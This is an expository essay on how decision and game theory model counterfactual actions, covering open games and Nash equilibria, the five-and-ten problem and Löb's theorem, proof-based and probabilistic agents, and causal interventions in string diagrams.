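The bars mark the values that actually occur, and each dash marks the place where alternatives go. Topos Institute's *A dynamic monoidal category for strategic games* (2022) explains the map as picking out a row and a column of a payoff matrix. In the prisoner's dilemma at (D, D), the two functions are

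- for the row player, C ↦ (0, 3) and D ↦ (1, 1)
- for the column player, C ↦ (3, 0) and D ↦ (1, 1).

Together, the two functions cover three of the four cells. Neither includes the payoffs for (C, C), because a deviation by one player from (D, D) can't reach that cell.

Gradient-based learning loses nothing in this way. The derivative of a loss function with respect to two sets of parameters is the pair of derivatives with respect to each set, so the whole can be recovered from its parts. Capucci traces much of what is distinctive about non-cooperative games to the fact that payoff functions don't recombine like this.

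### Two players in sequence

Capucci's example has one player with strategies ω in a game G, followed by another with strategies ξ in a game H. Given a starting state x̄, a payoff function u and the current profile (ω̄, ξ̄), the arena sends each player a function:

u_G(ω) = u(play_H(ξ̄, play_G(ω, x̄))),

u_H(ξ) = u(play_H(ξ, play_G(ω̄, x̄))).

The player in G can vary ω while ξ̄ stays the same, and the player in H can vary ξ while the move from G stays the same. Connecting the two stages produces these functions, so nobody has to write them down separately.

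Take the market entry game at the profile in which Firm 1 stays out and Firm 2 always enters. Firm 1 receives the function

enter ↦ (−10, −10), stay out ↦ (0, 5).

Firm 2 receives

always enter ↦ (0, 5), do the opposite ↦ (0, 5), copy ↦ (0, 0), never enter ↦ (0, 0).

Firm 2's function gives "always enter" and "do the opposite" the same payoffs, because these strategies differ only when Firm 1 enters, and Firm 1 has stayed out. A maximising Firm 2 therefore accepts both. The empty threat still passes the equilibrium test, which Capucci has moved into the arena but not made stricter.

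### Equilibria as fixed points

To complete the system, Capucci attaches each player's selection function to the arena as a component. This function takes the player's payoff function and returns the set of strategies the player would accept. The closed system then takes a profile ω̄ and returns a set of profiles, F(ω̄). In the example just given, this set contains the original profile and one other. Firm 1 stays out in both, and Firm 2 either always enters or does the opposite of Firm 1.

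Capucci proves that for any game in normal form, where a strategy profile leads directly to payoffs, ω̄ is a Nash equilibrium exactly when

ω̄ ∈ F(ω̄).

The proof follows ω̄ around the diagram. The Nashator gives each player the function that holds the other strategies fixed, and each selection function returns the maximising strategies. F(ω̄) is therefore the set of best responses to ω̄, and the condition matches the earlier one for a selection equilibrium. The paper does not explain in general how the equilibria of a composite game follow from those of its parts, and leaves this to later work.

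The diagram also shows that the assumption of unilateral deviation enters through the Nashator, an explicit component that holds the other players fixed and that a modeller can include or omit. Without it, the players receive one joint payoff function and can evaluate changes they make together. In the prisoner's dilemma, a pair who wanted the largest total payoff would then choose (C, C), which yields 4, compared with 3 if one player defects and 2 if both do. Capucci notes that there is a standard way to break up a coalition but none to form one, because its members must first agree on how to divide the payoffs.

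### The payoff function at the boundary

Capucci's construction addresses the complaint about where the players' comparisons take place, but it doesn't explain where the values they compare come from. Each stage except the last receives its payoff function from the stage after it. The modeller supplies the last stage's payoff function, u.

Capucci describes two ways to do this. The simpler one sends back the same function u whatever happens in the game. The other sends back the differences

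Δu(z̄)(z) = u(z) − u(z̄),

where z̄ is the actual outcome and z any other. In the market entry example, Firm 1 would then learn that entering changes its payoff by −10. Capucci prefers this version because it resembles the derivative used in training a learner. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect which strategy is best, however, and u must still have a value at every z.

Capucci leaves the arena's boundary open until the analysis begins, because the arena becomes hard to connect to anything else once the modeller attaches a starting state and a payoff function. But this also means that every alternative payoff in the system comes from a function that someone defined in advance. The play functions, too, must accept every strategy in Ω, whichever one the player uses. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms, Capucci's players now compare alternatives inside the game, but like Alexei and unlike Emmy,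 they still have a function from actions to results.

The Topos Institute model has the same feature, although its players change their strategies over time. After each round, a player sets the probability of each strategy in proportion to what it would have earned. If cooperating would have earned 2 and defecting 3, the new probabilities are 2/5 and 3/5. The payoff for the unused strategy affects the player's later behaviour, and the player receives it as part of the feedback from outside.

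### The Open Game Engine

The Open Game Engine is a Haskell library for building open games and checking their equilibria. CyberCat Institute's *From Equilibrium Checking to Learning with the Open Game Engine* describes how it works. An open game in the library has two functions. The first takes a strategy profile and returns the forward and backward processes that the profile produces. The second, called `evaluate`, takes a profile and a context and reports on the profile.

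In the mathematical theory, this report is a single true or false value. The engine returns a more detailed record for each decision, including the move and its payoff, the best available move and its payoff, and what the player could and couldn't see. Users can run `evaluate` on many profiles and see how the records change. For the market entry game at "stay out, always enter", the record would show Firm 1 receiving 0 from its best move. The engine checks a proposed profile, and searching for equilibria is a separate task.

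In 2025 CyberCat described a version for learning. It outputs a numerical payoff instead of true or false, and passes this to an optimiser, a program that repeatedly changes the strategy to raise the payoff. The composition rule changes little. If k contains the current estimates of each later state's value, then k′ gives updated estimates one step earlier, which is the basic calculation of dynamic programming. Decisions are simpler than in the equilibrium checker because they only have to pass the right payoff to the optimiser. The optimiser runs outside the open-games code, mainly for speed.

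CyberCat spent six months on a pilot project with a major airline, using this method to set ticket prices in competition with another carrier. The market suits a model built from parts because it includes connecting flights. The method can improve the airline's pricing policy while the competitor's stays fixed, and there are strong guarantees that this process converges. It can also let both policies learn at once, which has few guarantees, though CyberCat says it usually works well in practice. The post gives no figures for either approach.

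The optimiser can measure what a different policy would earn by running it in the model, so it never has to assume that a fixed program does something else. While the competitor's policy stays fixed, each trial is a unilateral deviation in the usual sense. When both policies change during training, a change in the airline's payoff may come from its own new prices or from the competitor's.

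## Why a deterministic agent's unchosen action leads to contradiction

The airline's optimiser can test a new price because the pricing policy is an input to its model. Emmy is inside her environment and has no function into which she can put a different action, because the world already contains her and the one action she takes. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody can yet explain how such an agent optimises, even in theory, without "major type errors", which means treating one kind of object as if it were another.

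Logic looks like a way to get the missing function. Emmy could take a complete description of her world, add the assumption that she takes a certain action, and deduce the payoff. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits Vladimir Slepnev with a precise version of this idea. Write A for the agent's action and U for the payoff that the world returns. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form

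A = a → U = u,

and once it has one for every action, it takes the action with the highest u. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent can prove that it won't take action a, it can also prove that a leads to any payoff whatever.

### The five-and-ten problem

The wiki article *5-and-10* describes informally how an agent that cares only about money could take a five-dollar bill when it could have taken a ten. The agent knows that it always takes the larger amount. It supposes that it takes the five, infers that the five must be the larger amount, and takes the five.

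Demski and Garrabrant turn the problem into two short programs, one for the agent and one for its universe:

```
A:  for a limited time, look for a proof of a sentence of the form
        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)
    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10, and x is greater than y
    if the search succeeds, return 5
    if it fails, return 10

U:  return whatever A returns
```

Each program can refer to the other's source code, and A can refer to its own, through a standard programming technique called quining.

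The agent takes the five only if it finds a proof that doing so yields more, and otherwise takes the ten by default. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the five, even though U assigns 10 to taking the ten.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Fix a formal system strong enough to reason about its own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, and write □P for "P is provable in this system". According to Löb's theorem, if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P. The theorem also holds inside the system:

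□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem implies that the system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can already prove. This is surprising because □P → P means only that if there is a proof of P, then P is true, and anyone who trusts the system believes that about every sentence.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies three conditions that yield the theorem once sentences can refer to their own provability:

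- if the system proves X, it also proves □X
- □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y)
- □X → □□X.

The proof uses a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then P", in symbols □L → P. Assume that the system proves □P → P. The argument then runs as follows:

1. □L → □(□L → P), because L is equivalent to □L → P.
2. □L → (□□L → □P), by the second condition.
3. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
4. □L → □P, from steps 2 and 3.
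5. □L → P, from step 4 and the assumption.
6. L, because step 5 is equivalent to L.
7. □L, by the first condition.
8. P, from steps 5 and 7.

The same reasoning creates a problem for common models of knowledge and belief. A logic of knowledge normally includes □P → P for every P, since whatever someone knows is true. If the logic also allows self-referential sentences, then by Löb's theorem it proves every P, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that the standard logics behind most models of agency, including those in game theory, are unsuitable for agents that reason about their own reasoning, and proposes two replacements. The players in the previous sections avoid this problem because their selection functions never refer to proofs about themselves.

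### How the agent comes to take the five

Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The second half looks wrong, since the universe pays 10 for the ten. To apply Löb's theorem, the agent has to show that a proof of P would make P true:

1. Suppose that P is provable, with a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The search then succeeds, because P has the required form with x = 5 and y = 0.
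3. The agent therefore returns 5, and the universe returns 5.
4. The first half of P is true, because A = 5 and U = 5.
5. The second half is also true, because "A = 10" is false and a false statement implies anything.
6. So P is true.

These steps only trace what two short programs do, so the formal system can carry them out. It therefore proves □P → P without assuming that P is provable. By Löb's theorem it also proves P, so the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

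Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no mistake. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" and "if A = 10 then U = 10" are both true. The agent can prove the second too, but its program acts only on a proof that favours the five.

Searching longer doesn't help the agent, because a longer search makes the spurious proof available. Strictly, the argument for an agent with a time limit requires a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives one, based on work by Critch. Let φ[k] be a sentence about a search limited to proofs of length at most k. Suppose the system proves, for all sufficiently large k, that a proof of φ[k] within the limit would make φ[k] true. Then φ[k] has a proof within the limit for every k above some threshold. If φ[k] is the sentence P for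 an agent with search limit k, every agent whose limit is above the threshold takes the five.

The same paper applies the theorem to a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program find the proof and both cooperate, so the theorem alone does not cause the problem.

### The values passed to the selection function

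In compositional game theory terms, the agent has computed a function k from its two actions to payoffs. The spurious proof gives k(5) = 5 and k(10) = 0, so argmax(k) = {5}. With the payoffs the agent would actually receive, k(5) = 5 and k(10) = 10, so argmax(k) = {10}. The selection function argmax is correct in both cases, but the spurious proof gives it the wrong k.

The true payoffs differ by 5, so by Ghani's error bound a maximiser still picks the ten if each estimate is off by less than 2.5. The spurious value for the ten is off by 10. The error affects only the rejected action, so the agent expects 5, gets 5, and doesn't notice the error. Rejecting the ten also makes the sentence "if A = 10 then U = 0" true, whereas the bad estimate of the payoff for defection in the earlier example stayed false whatever the player did.

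One could instead blame the use of the logical "if". *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that spurious proofs arise only because logical implication is used to represent "what would happen if", and that other formal systems could avoid this quite specific bug without much difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant would accept much of this diagnosis, since they say that the agent needs to reason about logically impossible situations, which most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't handle. But logical implication lets the agent derive payoffs from nothing more than a description of its world, and a replacement has to do the same.

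### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs meets the same problem. The usual way to evaluate an action is to condition on taking it, which means using the probability of each outcome B given the action a:

P(B | A = a) = P(B and A = a) / P(A = a).

If the agent is certain that it won't take a, the denominator is 0. The numerator is then also 0, because "B and A = a" can't be more probable than "A = a". The result is 0/0, which is undefined.

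The conditional probability p has to satisfy p × P(A = a) = P(B and A = a). Since the agent takes action a with probability zero, this becomes p × 0 = 0, which is true for every number p. The value of k at that action is therefore undetermined, just as it is in the logical version, where a contradiction implies every payoff.

A standard Bayesian agent can hardly avoid the problem, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its source code and its input, it also knows its action. Demski and Garrabrant note that dropping this idealisation doesn't remove the problem, since an agent with limited reasoning may still work out what it will do.

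The problem also affects a recent proposal for safer AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a system called Scientist AI. To keep its predictions from influencing events, the system could answer questions about what would happen if its output had no effect on the world. According to the paper, if this imagined situation is inconsistent with the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. As a precaution, a second copy of the system can judge whether showing people the answer would do harm. This may catch a dangerous answer, but the probability would still be undefined.

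### Searching for short proofs first

The design of the agent in the five-and-ten problem slightly favors the five, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because finding a proof can only lead the agent to take the five. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what both actions pay and act on the first one it finds. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the ten, because the straightforward proof that each bill pays its face value is very short.

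This works only while the universe is easy to analyse. If someone replaces U with a complicated program that gives the same outputs, the honest proof becomes longer because it has to work through the complications. The spurious proof can bypass them, because it derives the payoff for taking the ten from the fact that the agent won't take it. Once the universe is complicated enough, the spurious proof is shorter.

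Benson-Tilsen works out how the order of the search matters for an agent that can use an oracle to check whether any given sentence is provable. For each action, the agent tests the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first provable one. Benson-Tilsen shows that the recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first one tested. If a false payoff is provable for an action, then the agent provably doesn't take that action, so every payoff is provable for that action, and the agent records whichever it tested first.

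For the two bills, with ties going to the ten, two search orders give these results:

| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | Payoffs recorded | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | five pays 5, ten pays 0 | five |
| 0 | 0 | five pays 0, ten pays 10 | ten |

In the first row, suppose it is provable that the agent doesn't take the ten. Then "the ten pays 0" is also provable, and the agent tests it first, so it records 0 for the ten. It still records 5 for the five, so it doesn't take the ten. A proof that the agent rejects the ten would therefore be correct, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. In the second row, Löb's theorem instead gives a proof that the agent rejects the five. The agent correctly takes the ten, but it records a spurious value for the five.

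Garrabrant put forward a more ambitious idea, an informal conjecture that proof length can distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world in which one action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while any other action yields 5. The post uses this world to construct a statement that passes the proof-length test even though, intuitively, the action wouldn't make it true.

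### Uncertainty about the hardware

An AI that knows its source code perfectly might still be unsure of the machine it runs on, since a cosmic ray could flip a bit and change its action. Every action then has a probability above zero, so conditioning on an action never produces 0/0.

The conditional probabilities now exist, but they can be badly misleading. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent almost always takes the left path and goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent then does harm valued at −100. An agent that goes right must be damaged, so the expected value of going right is 10 − 100 = −90, and the agent goes left. Because it still goes right only when damaged, −90 remains the correct conditional expectation, even though a working agent would get 10 on the right path.

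Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar agent, which takes the best action only when a cosmic ray hits it. If the agent learned that it was about to take that action, it would pay a large sum to be reset. They attribute the error to confusing the possible causes of an action with its consequences.

Uncertainty about the situation doesn't stop spurious proofs either. An agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still construct the same kind of proof for the case in which it does.

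*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies joint AIXI, an agent for which every action always has positive probability. It is a variant of AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside, whereas joint AIXI predicts its actions and observations with a single probability distribution over whole histories. To evaluate an action, joint AIXI conditions on it, which also shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted that action.

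Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment there is, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never properly learns this rule, and the probability it assigns to the actual sequence of rewards, given the actions, falls towards zero. No computer program could generate these action sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one.

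The failure arises because the distribution is incomplete, meaning its probabilities can add up to less than 1. Rescaling them to add up to 1 at every step lets the agent learn to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. But the theorem that shows this covers only predictions about the action the agent takes at each step. Argmax also requires a correct value for the action the agent could have taken instead, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

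### Forced exploration

A learning agent can get evidence about an action by trying it. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least some small probability ε, even if the action looks bad. In the five-and-ten problem, it would sometimes take the ten, receive 10, and correct its estimate. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this can produce realistic values if the agent plays similar games often enough.

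The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew it wasn't about to explore, it could treat the present case as different from the exploratory ones and ignore what it had learned from them. Spurious proofs about its action could also return. One way to prevent this is a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

Even unpredictable exploration can give the wrong answer. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it, and is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code. If the agent steals only as a rare experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent would then conclude that stealing is worthwhile.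 But an agent that stole as a matter of policy would look untrustworthy, and the interviewer would treat it accordingly.

The experiment measures something close to a unilateral deviation, because the theft changes one action while the agent's program and the interviewer's opinion of it stay the same. The agent can find the value of k(steal) in that sense by exploring, but a policy of stealing would also change the source code the interviewer sees.

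### Defying proofs of one's own action

Vladimir Nesov proposed a different rule, known as "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks each action for a proof that it won't take it. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.

If the agent proved that it wouldn't take the ten, it would take the ten, and the formal system would have proved something false. As long as the system proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the agent never has to carry out the threat. Without a proof that taking the ten is impossible, the agent can't derive arbitrary payoffs from that action, and in the five-and-ten problem it takes the ten.

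Benson-Tilsen shows that, for the agents with an oracle described above, this is essentially the only search order that guarantees the best action. For each action, the agent must first test a payoff at least as high as any that could occur. If it starts with a lower payoff for some action, one can construct a universe in which that action has the highest payoff and the agent rejects it.

Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with the rule, because it has the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and an agent able to edit its source code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to probabilities. The natural counterpart is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

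*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious values can return through facts that are merely correlated with the choice. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. A brain scan might prove that it will picture 5. If it chose 10, it would also picture 10, which contradicts the rest of the description, so the agent can prove any payoff for choosing 10 without first proving directly what it will choose. This objection depends on how thorough the check is. An oracle for provability would find that the facts about the pictures together rule out choosing 10, which would trigger the rule, but an agent that checks only the proofs it has already found could miss this.

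The rule also works only when an agent is evaluating itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" gives a payoff of 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. A proof-based procedure for evaluating what the program should have done can prove that the program outputs neither "High" nor "Medium". It can then prove that either output would lead to the best payoff, so it may recommend "Medium". The rule can't prevent this, because the program outputs "Low" whatever is proved about it. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would count as an agent too.

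*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a dilemma in which an agent that accepts proofs about its own actions is vulnerable to spurious proofs, and one that defies them is vulnerable to the Troll Bridge problem. In that problem, an agent can swim across a river for a payoff of 0 or cross a bridge for a payoff of 1. However, a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses without expecting to gain by it, which makes the payoff negative.

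Suppose the agent can prove that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. It then expects a loss from crossing, so if it crossed anyway, it would do so without expecting a gain. Whether it was defying a proof or its logic was inconsistent, the troll would blow up the bridge. A proof that crossing leads to an explosion would therefore be correct, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so the agent swims. It would swim even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.0001 and it had at first thought an explosion very unlikely, although the troll would have left the bridge intact if the agent had expected a gain and crossed.

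Casper also describes a way out, which is to stop requiring an agent's counterfactual beliefs to follow from its conditional beliefs. The agent could then suppose that the bridge provably blows up, still believe that crossing would be safe, and cross for that reason. The proof fails because the step to an explosion no longer follows. But logical deduction was supposed to provide the missing function, and the agent now needs to get its belief about crossing from somewhere else.

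### The view from outside

Anyone who reads the five-and-ten problem can see that the agent should take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant think this is easy because the reader stands outside the problem. The problem statement describes the world with the agent's program left out, which makes the world a function of whatever program is put there.

Benson-Tilsen shows how the same step removes the difficulty in a formal setting. One can ask what the universe pays to each program that takes the ten, instead of what follows if this agent takes it. This gives the right values, provided that the payoff depends only on the action. Benson-Tilsen sets the method aside because the goal is to understand agents that use deduction, for example to recognise copies of themselves.

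Emmy can't observe how her possible actions relate to their results, because she only ever sees the result of the action she takes. Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals and that agents simply invent them. They reply that the puzzle would remain, because intelligent agents in the real world do something when they make decisions, and we still wouldn't know what it is. They are concerned that the theory fails even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger amount, and they aren't predicting that future machines will leave ten-dollar bills on the table.

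People manage this without trouble. Someone who knows they will take the ten may have a strange idea of what taking the five would involve, such as "I'd have to be blind". This belief does no harm because it is about the worse option, and the person still takes the ten. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the ten, so it takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant say they don't yet understand what people do differently.

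## Causal intervention: replacing the mechanism that sets the action

Someone reading the five-and-ten problem sees a world with the agent left out, whereas causal modelling starts from a complete world and removes the agent's action. To work out what would happen if the agent took the ten, a causal modeller deletes the agent's program from the model and puts the number 10 in its place, rather than assuming that the program returns 10. Because the program is gone, nothing in the changed model contradicts the new action.

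Judea Pearl and others developed this method using graphs and probabilities. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) restates it with boxes and wires, which makes it easy to compare with open games.

### Functional causal models

A functional causal model has endogenous variables, which it explains, and background variables, which it doesn't. Each endogenous variable Xᵢ has its own background variable Uᵢ and a deterministic box

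fᵢ : Pa(Xᵢ) ⊗ Uᵢ → Xᵢ.

Pa(Xᵢ) denotes the parents of Xᵢ, the endogenous variables that directly cause it. The box is the mechanism of Xᵢ. Each background variable Uᵢ has no causes inside the model, and a state gives the probabilities of its values. No variable may cause itself, directly or through other variables. "Deterministic" has the same meaning as before, so the definition works in any Markov category. With finite sets, the mechanisms are ordinary functions and all the randomness in the model comes from the background variables.

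Lorenz and Tull use the example of Mary, who took no aspirin last night and woke up with a headache. Let X be 1 if she takes aspirin and Y be 1 if she wakes up with a headache. To put numbers on it, suppose that the background variable for Y has three possible values:

- with probability 0.5, no headache is coming
- with probability 0.3, a headache is coming that aspirin would prevent
- with probability 0.2, a headache is coming that aspirin would not prevent.

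The mechanism for Y combines this value with X and returns 0 or 1.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces some of the mechanisms and leaves the others as they are. The most common kind, written do(X = x), replaces the box for X with the fixed value x. Everything that X affects then receives x as input, while the causes of X keep their original values or probabilities. Under do(X = 1), Mary takes the aspirin regardless of her usual habits, and the probability that she wakes up with a headache is 0.2.

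Interventions can also be less drastic. Lorenz and Tull describe a health policy that gives young people a 90 per cent chance of not smoking and leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. The policy replaces the mechanism for smoking with one that depends partly on age, so it adds an arrow to the graph.

In their 2026 paper on abstraction, Lorenz and Tull separate the removal of a mechanism from the choice of a new value. Their abstract Do-query deletes the mechanism for X and leaves the wire open, so X becomes an input and the rest of the diagram becomes a function of it. Plugging in x then gives do(X = x). They consider the first step the essence of the intervention because it doesn't depend on the value. That step also turns a model in which the action already had a cause into a function from actions to results, which Emmy lacked.

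If the mechanisms are deterministic and the background is known, this function has exactly one value at each action, as a selection function requires. If the background involves chance, its values are probability distributions. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, prove that for any choice of causes to set and effects to observe, exactly one string diagram leads from the causes to the effects using each mechanism at most once, so a complete model gives only one way to compute the answer.

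### Counterfactuals as parallel worlds

The probability of 0.2 doesn't answer the question about Mary, because it ignores what we know about her. She had a headache, so one was coming. Lorenz and Tull handle this by running two copies of the mechanisms on the same background variables:

```
                 ┌── actual world:          X = 0,   Y = 1
background ──────●
                 └── counterfactual world:  X* = 1,  Y* = ?
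```

They formalize "all else being the same" by having the actual and counterfactual worlds share the same background. In the actual world, we condition on the facts that Mary took no aspirin and had a headache. This rules out the first value of the background variable and raises the probabilities of the other two from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. In the counterfactual world, we intervene to set X* to 1. Mary would then have a headache only if it were the kind that aspirin doesn't prevent, so the answer is 0.4.

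The general definition of a counterfactual allows any number of worlds but requires an observed fact in one world and a question about another. Lorenz and Tull therefore object to calling every "what if" question a counterfactual. An experiment can answer "what happens if we give people aspirin?", but nobody can go back and give aspirin to the same Mary who didn't take any.

De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, shows how much this matters with an invented drug trial. The average health score is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is 2.8 below average. In one model, people keep their position relative to the average, so Alice would have scored 6.9 at dose 6. In another, people who score below average at dose 4 score above average at dose 6, and Alice would have scored 12.6. Both models fit every possible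 result of the trial, so De Lara concludes that the modeller has to choose between them.

Checking for an equilibrium doesn't require this choice. Someone who has lost a fair bet on a coin toss can truthfully say that the other call would have won. But the equilibrium check compares the expected payoffs before the toss, and these are the same for both calls.

### The small miracle

Lorenz and Tull point out that Mary could not have taken the aspirin with everything else the same, including the mechanism that determines whether she takes it. If a variable's mechanism is deterministic and all its causes stay the same, its value stays the same too. An alternative therefore needs a change in the causal structure, which the intervention provides.

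They compare this change to the "small miracle" in David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, though they note important differences. For Lewis, the closest world in which Mary takes the aspirin has the same past as ours until shortly before she takes it. Then a small local event breaks our laws of nature, which hold again afterwards.

Lewis didn't think this gave anyone the power to break laws of nature. *Counterfactuals in Branching Time* (2021) summarises his argument. Suppose the past and the laws together determine that someone raises their hand. If they had not raised it, either the past would have been different or a law would have been broken. But the law could have been broken before the action, and the person need not have caused that.

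The other option is to keep the laws and change the past. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) does this for causal models by keeping every mechanism and letting the background variables differ between the actual and counterfactual worlds. Suppose the earlier agent, which cooperates on reading 0 and defects on reading 1, has read 0. Under backtracking, "it defected" means that it read 1, whereas under intervention it defected after reading 0. The two methods give different payoffs for defecting whenever the input also affects the payoff.

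Backtracking doesn't work for a program that cooperates on every input, because no background would make it defect. The interchange interventions in Lorenz and Tull's 2026 paper have the same limit, because they set a variable only to values it takes on some input to the model. This restriction may suit neural networks better than arbitrary settings. A do-intervention can set the action to "defect" even if the program never defects.

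### A unilateral deviation is an intervention

The intervention on a player's strategy turns out to be the same calculation as the unilateral deviation in compositional game theory. To show this, take a closed arena, in which the modeller has already supplied the starting state and the payoff function. It gives an outcome function q from strategy profiles to results. Now build a causal model with a variable Sᵢ for each player's strategy and a variable R for the result. Each Sᵢ is a root, meaning that no other endogenous variable causes it, and has the fixed value σᵢ. The mechanism for R is q. For two players, the relevant diagrams are:

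```
the profile σ:      [ σ₁ ]── S₁ ──┐
                                  ├──[ q ]── R
                    [ σ₂ ]── S₂ ──┘

do(S₁ = x):         [ x  ]── S₁ ──┐
                                  ├──[ q ]── R
                    [ σ₂ ]── S₂ ──┘

the Do-query:                S₁ ──┐
                                  ├──[ q ]── R
                    [ σ₂ ]── S₂ ──┘
```

The proof has four steps:

1. Before any intervention, the model returns q(σ).
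2. The intervention do(Sᵢ = x) replaces σᵢ with x. By definition, it changes no other mechanism, so every other player keeps their strategy and q stays the same.
3. The model now returns q(σ[i ↦ x]), which is kᵢ(x).
4. This holds for every x, so the Do-query that leaves Sᵢ open is the function kᵢ.

A profile is therefore a selection equilibrium exactly when each player's selection function accepts their current strategy, given the Do-query on that strategy.

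The argument also covers sequential games. We can split q into one mechanism per move, each of which applies a player's strategy to the earlier moves. An intervention on Sᵢ then leaves earlier moves unchanged and recalculates later ones. In the market entry game, suppose Firm 1 stays out and Firm 2 always enters. If we intervene to make Firm 1 enter, Firm 2's strategy stays the same, so both enter and each gets −10, as before. We can also intervene directly on a move, which gives Ghani and colleagues' unilateral deviation operator.

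The proof relies on each strategy having its own root. If there were an arrow from S₁ to S₂, Column's strategy could change when Row's did, and the deviation would no longer be unilateral. In Capucci's version, the Nashator keeps deviations unilateral by holding the other players' strategies at their current values.

The causal model also shows why substitution works where conditioning fails. When both prisoners cooperate, the model gives probability 0 to Row's defection, so conditioning on it yields 0/0. Intervening to make Row defect yields 3, because the mechanism q has a value for that combination of moves.

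### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) makes the same connection by starting with causal models and adding players. In its causal games, some variables are decisions, which have no mechanism until a player chooses one, and others are payoffs. The paper also adds a variable for each player's decision rule. Arrows into this variable show what the player takes into account when choosing the rule, including the other players' rules. A rationality relation specifies which rules are acceptable in response, much as a selection function does.

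These extra variables make it possible to distinguish post-policy interventions, which happen after the players have chosen their rules, from pre-policy interventions, which happen before. The other players can adapt only to a pre-policy intervention.

In one of their examples, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system sees only the worker's education. The worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one.

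If someone forces the worker to go to university after the hiring system has chosen its rule, the result depends on which equilibrium the players were in. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, and the system may reject anyone who does. The worker could then get an average payoff of −1.5, from the cost of university alone. In another equilibrium the system hires graduates, and the worker gets 3.5.

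If the system learns of the intervention before deciding whom to hire, it can't infer anything from a degree, because every worker now has one. The firm gains 0.5 on average by hiring a random worker and loses 0.5 by rejecting one, so the system hires everyone and the worker gets 3.5. Hammond and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which a public lottery sends half of all workers to university. The system again hires everyone, and the average payoff is 4.25.

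A unilateral deviation is a post-policy intervention. Game theorists usually leave this implicit, but in a causal game the modeller has to choose between pre-policy and post-policy interventions.

Counterfactuals are harder to define in causal games because players may randomise. Infinitely many combinations of a deterministic function and background noise can produce the same random behaviour, and they may imply different answers about what a player would have done. By default, Hammond and colleagues treat a player's randomisation as independent across decision rules and situations, so the random outcome under one rule is no evidence of what it would have been under another.

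### The five-and-ten problem by intervention

The five-and-ten problem needs only two variables, the agent's action A and the payoff U. The mechanism for A is the agent's program. The mechanism for U returns the value of A.

| Model | A | U |
|---|---|---|
| With the original program | 5 | 5 |
| After do(A = 5) | 5 | 5 |
| After do(A = 10) | 10 | 10 |

The Do-query on A gives k(5) = 5 and k(10) = 10, so an agent that chooses the argmax of k takes the ten.

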